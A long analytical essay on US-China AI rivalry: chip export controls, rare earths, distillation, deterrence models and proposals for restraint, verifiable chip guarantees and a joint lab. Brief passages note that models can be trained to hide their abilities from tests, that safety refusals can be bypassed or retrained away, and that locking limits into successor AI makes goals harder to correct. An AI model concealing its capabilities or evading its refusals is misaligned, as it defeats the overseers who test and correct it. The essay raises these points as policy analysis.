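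China's most effective measure also came in April, days after Trump announced large new tariffs. It required licences to export seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working at high temperatures. On 30 September, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long made a similar claim over foreign chips made with American technology.

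Both governments backed down within weeks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China suspended its October measures for the same period, and in November it suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. But China still required licences for the seven rare earths, and the United States still restricted exports of its best chips.

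### The sales that Washington allowed and Beijing held up

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips, but its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times that of the H20. ABC News reports that a January 2026 rule then let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide on applications case by case.

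These sales could have reached more than 879,000 AI chips, the number BIS approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies asked to sell 3.4 million. The approvals allowed Tencent to buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military backing.

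Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If the 879,000 chips were all about as powerful as an H200, which matches the H100 in computing speed, they would have increased that total by nearly 45%. That increase is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by then.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. In September, Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed for about ten companies, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

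Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had stopped shipping them and did not expect further sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials then pressed Chinese companies to choose domestic chips. This pressure slows Chinese AI in the short run but guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

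While Washington was licensing chip sales to China, it was also preparing to limit the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers there are exempt.

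The two policies are inconsistent. Stan reports that each approved buyer could have up to 75,000 H200s delivered to China, 100 times the number that triggers a licence requirement for a data centre abroad. A Chinese company would probably accept closer American supervision if it rented chips, but the new rule makes renting harder.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the day the rule took effect, without settling the disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). But on 24 November, a week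 after its threat, the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Beijing seems to want to keep the truce even while it objects to new chip rules.

The truce now depends on short extensions. On 9 November both governments extended their suspensions by two months (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The end dates in the table come from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

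| Measure | Country | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (December 2024) | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
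| Case-by-case licences for the H200 (January 2026) | United States | Available, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Limits on remote access to chips (November 2026) | United States | In force |

### When mutual dependence deters

Trade often gives one country far more power than its share of world output would suggest. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the same payment system or the same leading chipmaker. A government with authority over a hub can cut off a rival (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

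Export controls let governments restrict supply and collect information about buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict chips made in Taiwan because the factories there use American tools and software. Licensing also gives officials information, because applicants must explain who will use a product and for what. In 2025, foreign companies complained that China's applications for rare earth export licenses asked for commercially sensitive details.

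Farrell and Newman mostly describe cases in which one side controls the hub. An older idea may fit better when each side controls something the other needs. A 2011 RAND paper, *Conflict with China*, argued that the US and Chinese economies depended on each other so heavily that the result was "a form of mutually assured economic destruction". Even the winner of an economic war would regret it, the paper predicted, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Mutual Assured Economic Destruction*. The paper also warned the United States not to let the balance of dependency shift too far in China's favor.

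Such a threat deters only if both countries are vulnerable and neither can escape soon. Suppose that a cut-off does damage *D* in the first year, and that the damage falls steadily to zero over the *T* years it takes to find a replacement. The total damage is then

D × T / 2

If losing chips initially cost China 100 a year, and that loss fell steadily to zero over the eight years needed to replace them, the total would be 400. If losing rare earths initially cost the United States 200 a year, and the loss fell the same way over three years, the total would be 300. An American government that expected to gain 150 by cutting off all chips would hold back, because China's response would cost it twice as much. But if new mines, factories and stockpiles cut the replacement time to one year, the response would cost only 100, and the United States would gain by going ahead. In this example, the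 Chinese threat no longer deters the United States once replacement takes less than 18 months.

Each country has good reason to become self-sufficient, but doing so weakens the deterrent that protects both. It may also tempt a government to use its leverage before it declines. If China expects the value of its threat to restrict mineral exports to fall from 300 today to 100 in two years, its demands are more likely to succeed now. But carrying out the threat would weaken it faster, because each shortage leads more buyers to fund mines elsewhere, as Japan did after 2010.

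Whether dependence leads to peace may also depend on what a country expects to happen next. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that a dependent country will stay peaceful if it expects trade to continue, but may turn to force if it expects to lose that trade. In a simple version of the theory, trade brings a benefit *B* if it continues, losing it costs *L*, and the chance that it continues is *p*. Dependence is then worth

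pB − (1 − p)L

Suppose a country gains 10 if trade continues and loses 30 if it is cut off, because it has built its industry around the imports. The expected value of depending on the trade is 6 if the chance of it continuing is 90%, and −10 if the chance is 50%. If the chance is below 75%, the country is better off not depending on the trade.

Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and cut off the supply that summer. Japan's leaders expected to grow weaker every month, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of South-East Asia.

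China could not get advanced chips by capturing TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because they would soon stop working without foreign machines, parts and engineers. Nuclear weapons also make a war potentially far more destructive than anything Japan expected in 1941. But chip controls do change how much China has to lose from a war. If China could buy TSMC's best chips, it would suffer along with the United States when a war stopped production. Without access to them, China would lose less, and might even see the destruction of the factories as a way to end the American lead. This is unlikely to make China start a war, but it removes one reason to avoid one.

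The theory is better at explaining why China limits its purchases of American chips. Washington allowed sales of the H20, stopped them and allowed them again within two years, then licensed sales of the H200 and tightened its rules on rented chips. Beijing has good reason to think the chance of a secure supply is below 75%. If it expects a 20% chance of another cut-off each year, the chance of going five years without one is about a third.

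### Four years of denial and their results

The controls have clearly limited China's compute. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that China acquired only about 10% of the world's AI compute after 2022. If China had kept buying chips at the old rate, it might have about twice as much. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Williams 2025, *Winning the Defining Contest*).

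Chinese production has not made up the difference. Huawei is on course to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and part of its earlier output came from abroad. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC, misled about who the customer was, had made more than two million chip components for Huawei's AI processors.

The export controls have probably helped push China to develop its own chips faster. In 2024 China set up a third state chip fund worth about $47 billion, and Williams writes that Xi made technological self-reliance a central economic aim. But Beijing announced the goal of replacing foreign chips in 2015, seven years before the controls, so it would have spent heavily anyway. Selling China more chips now would reduce Huawei's sales without persuading Beijing to give up on the company.

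Smuggling has weakened the controls a great deal. If Epoch AI's median is right, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 had arrived illegally. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In a written statement, Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", though Nvidia has built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect it.

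The sales that American companies have lost are large for Nvidia but small for the American economy. Nvidia's Chinese revenue was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, and Huang has estimated that the market could be worth $50 billion a year, which is still only about 0.15% of American GDP. AI chips have also been scarce, so a chip that Alibaba can't buy usually goes to someone else. In a shortage, the controls mostly change who has the world's compute and hardly reduce the total. They would cost more in a slump, when Nvidia might have no other buyer.

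An effect on models is much harder to see. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the gap between US and Chinese models at three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In August 2026 Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he would not be surprised if Chinese developers led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027. By December the best Chinese model was still well behind on Artificial Analysis's new index.

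The controls may still have kept the gap from closing, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with twice the compute. But a sevenfold American lead in compute has so far produced a lead of only months in models. Chinese developers have partly made up the difference with more efficient methods and smuggled or rented chips. A compute shortage probably does more to limit how many people and companies can use a model, and how many experiments its developers can run. Those limits would matter much more if AI began doing most of the research.

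### Distillation as a way round denial

Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers without having that model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). If the answers include worked reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the results.

DeepSeek showed how well this works in its January 2025 paper on R1, with R1 as the teacher. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most written with R1's help. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47%.

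Distillation is also cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000 in total. Training a frontier model costs hundreds or thousands of times as much.

The dispute has since moved to governments. In September 2026, US officials accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American products, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times. When Washington made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "baseless". It can be hard to prove where a model's abilities came from, because developers routinely distil their own models and the public web is now full of text written by AI.

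A follower that uses distillation still needs a good model of its own to train and chips to serve its users. It also has to wait for the leader to release a model worth copying, so distillation is better at keeping a lag short than at ending it. Distillation would not help a follower copy models that a company kept for its own research, which might be the most important ones in an intelligence explosion.

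American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, checking who their customers are and hiding their models' reasoning, but each step makes the product less convenient or less informative for honest users. Davidson says that to outgrow the world, a country would have to stop foreign distillation, among other things, which implies that distillation helps to preserve a balance. But distillation also reduces the reward for developing a better model, which could slow progress in both countries.

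### Do controls preserve a balance or prevent one?

Amodei argued for controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI better than nearly all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could get them, both countries would have such systems, and China could combine them with its larger industrial base to take the lead, especially in weapons. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought this temporary lead might become lasting.

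The essay therefore supports controls both as a way to stop Chinese dominance and as a way to achieve American dominance. Which of the two they do depends on how much compute matters compared with factories. A crude index can illustrate this. Take the American lead in compute as 7.2 to 1, from Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10%, and the Chinese lead in factory robots as 5 to 1. Give compute a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The ratio of American to Chinese strength is then

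7.2^w × (1/5)^(1 − w)

Without controls, suppose that China had 20% of the compute and the United States 62%, so the first number falls to 3.1.

| Weight on compute | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

If compute and factories matter equally, the two countries are nearly balanced with or without the controls, which only determine who is slightly ahead. If compute matters much more, the United States is ahead even without the controls, and they double its lead. So if AGI will do most of the valuable work, the controls look like a step towards American dominance. The argument that they preserve a balance is more convincing for AI like today's, which still needs factories and people around it.

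Williams favours export controls for the sake of American primacy, and treats China as a peer that the United States has to outpace. He wants Washington to combine controls and limits on investment in China with fast adoption of AI at home. The best argument for this is that withholding chips gains the United States time with little sacrifice while China can't make its own. But if Chinese EUV machines work by around 2030, an American lead that had not become decisive would shrink, and the United States would no longer be able to withhold anything China needed.

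Huang and others argue instead that the United States should sell chips to China. In his statement, Huang says the United States benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first and in greater numbers. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA system, so switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that software. Sales to China would also pay for American research and take customers from Huawei. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

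Chinese leaders also see that the aim is to keep China dependent. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark offended them and contributed to their campaign against the H20. The strategy works only if China accepts the chips, and Chinese customs held up chips that Washington had already approved.

Chips also provide little leverage once they have been delivered. An H200 bought in 2026 will still work in 2030, so a later cut-off would only stop China from adding more. Rented compute gives the United States more leverage, because the owner of a data centre can monitor how much a customer uses and disconnect them within minutes. The customer could still train a model on rented chips and keep it. But a limited supply of rented compute, under inspection, would let China share in the gains from AI while leaving the United States able to respond to a bid for dominance. The November 2026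 rule allows this in principle, through licences. Its value as leverage will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether Chinese companies trust them to last.

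## How a leading country could reassure its rival

A country that leads in AI could try to make its rival less afraid, rather than hold it back with export controls or threats of sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by showing that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The paper calls this strategy restraint.

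A promise of restraint does not preserve a balance of power, because the United States would keep building the most powerful AI it could and might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would give up only what Patell and Guest call "trampling", using that advantage to threaten another country's survival. If the United States forced China to abandon a territorial claim, it would be dominant but would not clearly have broken its promise.

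Patell and Guest argue that a promise by the US government matters even though private companies build American AI, because the government buys AI from these companies for military use and may become more closely involved with them. Beijing may also see the companies as part of the American state. Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, to American national power, even though DeepMind is based in London.

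### How much reassurance is enough

An imperfect guarantee can be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure about the future. Suppose a preventive war would do China 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. China does better to wait as long as it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 20%.

Trampling can happen only if AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, the United States gets that advantage, and Washington wants to use it against China. Suppose China puts these chances at 60%, 50% and 80%, which makes the overall chance 24%, and considers that high enough to attack. If American reassurance lowered the last figure to 60%, the overall chance would fall to 18%, and China would wait. A fairly small change in what Beijing believes about American intentions could therefore prevent a war.

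The more destructive the war, the less reassurance China needs. If nuclear retaliation raised the losses from war to 80, China would wait unless it thought the chance of trampling was above 80%. The reassurance also has to last only until China expects to catch up or gain some other advantage. In the hardest case, where China is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and want to use it, Patell and Guest doubt that anything Washington could do today would be enough.

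### Why a stronger country's promises are hard to believe

A promise that binds a country today may be easy to break once the country is much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. For example, a $300 billion penalty for breaking a promise is 1% of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.1% of one ten times as large.

A leading country's intentions can also change, which has been called the type shift problem. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that this can happen even without AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. In 2002, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the United States lawfully withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller countries.

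Diplomats can repeat their assurances as governments change, and can learn whether the other side believes them. But a private assurance costs nothing, so an aggressive government would give it too. Researchers in international relations therefore look for costly signals, which fall into four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means accepting a cost that the country pays only if it breaks its word. The United States could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty when it uses powerful AI, and its reputation would suffer if it didn't.
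- **Sunk costs** are costs that a country pays now, whatever it does later. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that Washington pay to fix flaws in open-source software used all over the world.
- **Installment costs** are future costs that the country also pays whatever it does. One example is a long-term programme of research into making AI models follow published rules.
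- **Reducible costs** are costs that a country pays now but recovers if it keeps its promise. It could put AI chips in a third country, which would seize them after an attack.

Patell and Guest test these signals in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader gives up *m* to send a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival waits, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V_D by using it, while a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader uses the advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is more than *c*.

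The table shows what an aggressive leader gets after it has sent each signal.

| Signal | If it uses its advantage | If it holds back | If the rival attacks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | V_D − m | 0 | −c |
| Sunk costs | V_D − m | −m | −c − m |
| Installment costs | V_D − m | −m | −c |
| Reducible costs | V_D − m | 0 | −c − m |

With sunk or installment costs, an aggressive leader always gains V_D by using its advantage, because it pays *m* either way. With tied hands or reducible costs, it holds back if

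m ≥ V_D

If dominance is worth 60 to the leading country, a penalty of at least 60 is enough to deter it. Both types of leader then send the signal and hold back, so the rival is safe even though it still doesn't know which type it faces.

Sunk costs can't reveal the leader's type either. Suppose war would leave each side 20 worse off. A restrained leader would give up at most 20 to avoid it. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 80, because avoiding war also preserves its chance to gain 60. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Tied hands can expose an aggressive leader only if the penalty is at least 80 and the leader would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. That could happen if it feared that its rival would soon build powerful AI as well, but this seems unusual.

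Patell and Guest also calculate what happens if a restrained leader may turn aggressive after sending its signal. If the probability of this is *p*, they find that the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B

which is 20% when war costs the rival 20 and trampling costs it 100. This formula assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will use its advantage. But in their own model a penalty of 60 would still stop that leader, since it stops any aggressive leader who values dominance at 60 or less. Changing intentions defeat a large enough penalty only if they also make dominance more attractive, for example by raising its value from 60 to 90.

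The power shift problem is therefore the more serious one for tied hands and reducible costs. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty to stop it from breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it, and other countries might have no way to punish a United States that had outgrown them all. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant is less pleasant than being an admired and prosperous country, but they don't think it would be enough.

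### Removing the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling impossible or very difficult, so the rival no longer has to trust the leader's intentions. The leader could build AI without the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other countries, whoever gives the order. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it.

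A rival would have several reasons to doubt such a guarantee:

- Users can often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.
- The rival would have to know that the United States had no other powerful models in a secret data centre.
- An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or chemistry that people could use to build them.
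- The system might help to build a successor without the same limits.

Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass its limits on to the next. But this would deliberately make an AI system's goals harder to change, and safety researchers want people to be able to correct them. Someone could also use the same method to lock in much worse goals.

Limits built into chips could be harder to remove than limits built into models, but such chips may take several years to develop. For now, publishing a specification is mainly a way for a government to commit itself to the limits, because removing them would be embarrassing.

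Patell and Guest see institutional checks as another way to make a promise harder to break. A president could appoint officials known for restraint, or let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-designed weapons. Congress could also take back some control over decisions to go to war. Under current law, a president who uses force without Congress's approval must generally stop within 60 days, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under that law. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-directed strike might use no soldiers and end within a day, so a new law would need different wording to cover it.

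These checks are more practical than guarantees about future models, and a democracy has an advantage in using them. China would struggle to offer anything similar if it took the lead, because the Communist Party controls the legislature. But new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest discuss three more speculative schemes, and say it isn't obvious that the United States should accept any of them.

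**Escrow** would put valuable assets in the hands of a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Money would work badly because the United States could wait until it was returned and then attack. AI chips might work better because they could stay in another country indefinitely while American companies used them over the internet. The deposit would have to grow with the economy. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.7% of the $140 trillion economy that 8% growth would produce after 20 years. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, unless the country holding them destroyed them first.

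Active shields would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. The United States would have to convince China that these shields made up most of its forces and that it couldn't trigger them by faking an attack. China would gain by learning how to hide a real attack from the shields. It would be simpler to stop a weapon from working inside another country's borders, because the weapon would only have to detect its own location.

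**Automatic degradation** would disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected that the United States had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Automatic degradation could be disastrous if China fooled the system into shutting down American defences. The larger the penalty, the more certain the United States would need to be that this couldn't happen.

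### Chips that could enforce a balance

In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a more direct way to preserve a balance of power. Each chip would contain a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed casing. This processor could prove what the chip had been used for without revealing the owner's secrets, and could also block forbidden uses. They describe several "balance of power guarantees", some of which would not need special chips.

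| Guarantee | What the countries would verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Model size, amount of data and computing operations | Better methods get more from the same inputs |
| Limits on total compute | Number of AI chips in data centres | The leader gives up growth |
| Limits on ability | Results of tests on each model | Developers could train a model to hide its abilities |
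| Access to the best models | That rivals can run each leading model on their own chips | Automatic enforcement probably needs a trusted third party |
| Mutual veto | That each chip runs only with a current licence from both sides | Either side could abuse its veto |
| A single shared project | That nobody does frontier work elsewhere | Very demanding politically |
| Limits on armed forces | Numbers of drones and other weapons | Armies could convert civilian drones |

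Equal limits on training would still leave the United States with an advantage. It has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so it could run many more AI workers, including some that looked for better training methods. An equal limit on total compute would remove this advantage, but the United States would have to switch off about 86% of its compute to match China's level. Freezing American compute until China caught up would let the United States keep what it has, but would still sacrifice years of growth.

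The veto is more promising because the countries would rarely have to use it. A country that had fallen behind could threaten to shut down the leader's chips unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to MAIM without the physical attacks, and a shutdown is much easier to reverse than a missile strike. A veto could also help prevent economic dominance, since the country that was behind could bargain for a share of the growth. But each government would have to accept that the other could interrupt its hospitals, banks and army if they relied on these chips.

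Much of the necessary technology did not exist in 2025. A determined developer could fool every available test of an AI system's abilities. Commercial chips had some security features, but their makers had not designed them to resist a powerful state. Each country would also worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the hardware design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor and its own casing. A device would then lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

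Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If they always recognised a bad chip, the chance of catching at least one out of *n* would be

1 − 0.999^n

Inspecting a random 0.1% of chips would give a 63% chance of finding at least one bad chip if there were 1,000 of them and over 99% if there were 5,000, but only 0.1% if there were one. Sampling could therefore help to prevent a large secret training programme, which would need many chips. It would do little to stop someone from stealing a model, because one bad chip might be enough for that.

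Governments would also have to find and register existing powerful chips that lack these processors. This could take a long time because the number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain.

A leader would prefer to offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It could promise not to develop technology that would undermine its rival's nuclear deterrent, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons, while keeping most of the economic benefits of its lead. A follower has reason to refuse this offer and demand a balance of power guarantee early on, because if it waits until an unexpected new weapon appears, it may already be too far behind to bargain.

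### Mutual restraint or riding out the transition

Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting them, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the rival. Retaliation is a weak deterrent to covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Two RAND proposals from 2026 rely mainly on protection, and one adds reassurance.

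Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others, and to work with China on shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He doesn't expect promises to be enough when there is so little trust, so the United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing in its own AI, and protect its data centres and the rest of society. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

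This would reduce the fear of sudden attack, but the two countries would give up different things. The follower would lose a threat it might need to stop the leader, while the leader would promise not to attack a rival it already expected to beat. Patell and Guest's kind of restraint would give the follower something in return, because the leader would also have to promise not to use its finished AI to destroy the follower.

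Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy is meant to keep the United States safe however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and quickly develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that even a rival that got to AGI first would gain little by attacking.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, objects that rapidly self-improving AI might overtake any defence before the defender could adapt. This is a serious problem for both proposals. Mazarr's strategy depends on the gradual progress he expects, and looks much weaker if AI improves that quickly.

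The critique also finds an inconsistency in Rideout, which doubts that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI but would have a new intelligence centre spot dangerous AI weapons early. This is less of a problem than it seems, because armies usually have to build and test weapons where others might see them, while a change in how a laboratory does its research leaves fewer traces. Cyberweapons are an exception, since a country can develop them out of sight.

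Rideout is also meant to keep as many options open as possible for American leaders. A later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", goes further. In Clark's summary (2026, *Import AI 473*), the United States would invest in AI safety, tools to verify possible agreements and plans for emergencies, while trying to secure a geopolitical advantage. Keeping options open is sensible when nobody knows how AI will develop, but it conflicts with restraint, because a government reassures its rival by giving up options. Beijing has little reason to relax if Washington keeps the option of dominance.

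### A leader could keep its promise and still outgrow its rival

Even if the United States kept all these promises, an American economy growing at 8% a year would still pull away from a Chinese economy growing at 4%. Patell and Guest count this in favour of restraint, arguing that the United States might have little reason to trample anyone if it could outgrow and out-innovate its rivals. Brundage and Werner expect Beijing to be less frightened by an America that uses AI for broad economic growth than by one that uses it for military supremacy or to stir up dissent in China.

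They are probably right about the risk of war, but a promise not to destroy China would not protect its markets, allies or influence. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting both countries, the promise would also offer Beijing little that it doesn't already have.

Protecting the AI industry could even widen the economic gap. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that small advantages in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge. If accidents cut one country's annual growth from 8% to 7% while a more resilient rival kept growing at 8%, the rival would gain about 20% on it in 20 years.

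To reassure China about economic dominance, the United States would have to promise it a share of the gains, and China would have to believe that the payments would continue. In the earlier example of a declining state, a guaranteed 0.4 of the prize in every period would have prevented a war, but the rising state could later cut this to 0.1. A deposit in escrow could make the promise believable. Cutting the share would gain the rising state 0.3 a period. If it also values each period at 0.9 of the one before, that gain is worth

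0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3

The deposit would therefore have to be worth as much as the whole prize for three periods, and no government is likely to hand over that much. Smaller arrangements, such as access to rented compute or the best models, would be easier to start but also easier to withdraw.

### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States itself, though some Americans would object to giving up power to calm an adversary. A war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, so avoiding one may be worth more than keeping the ability to overpower China. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war.

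Public promises, more oversight by Congress and limits on first strikes would take little from a government that had no wish to destroy China. Active shields and automatic shutdowns are harder to justify, because they could fail when the United States needed to defend itself. If such a scheme added 5 units to expected US losses, and a war with China would mean a loss of 100 units, the scheme would have to reduce the chance of war by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile.

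China might also demand more once the United States had shown it could bind itself, such as limits on American support for Taiwan. Patell and Guest think Washington should accept reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, and refuse others. They leave open how the United States could keep its commitments from expanding.

Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing not only that it will respect China's sovereignty but also that it does not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's authority. People who support American primacy because they fear dictatorship could accept a promise not to invade China but reject one that protected its rulers. The Party may not see much difference between the two. If millions of Chinese people got round the restrictions on American AI and asked it about politics, its answers could look to Beijing like an attack, even if no American official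 had planned one.

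## Joint development, shared gains and agreed limits

A promise of restraint would leave the United States free to build AI that China lacks. The two governments could instead agree to build advanced AI together, to share the income from it, or to limit how capable either country's AI can become. Any of these would require them to check on each other far more than they do now.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

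In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The new laboratory would combine their researchers, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, so that it quickly had more compute than anyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, which runs finished models, roughly equally, because otherwise one might be able to run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

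Supporters of a joint laboratory prefer it to disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, whereas giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. Software is also easy to copy, so a leader can bring its rival level immediately by sharing its model. If both countries get each advance on the same day, neither gains a lead it could use against the other. A promise to share would not be enough, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. The joint laboratory therefore has to be the best in the world, so that both governments know they have the best model.

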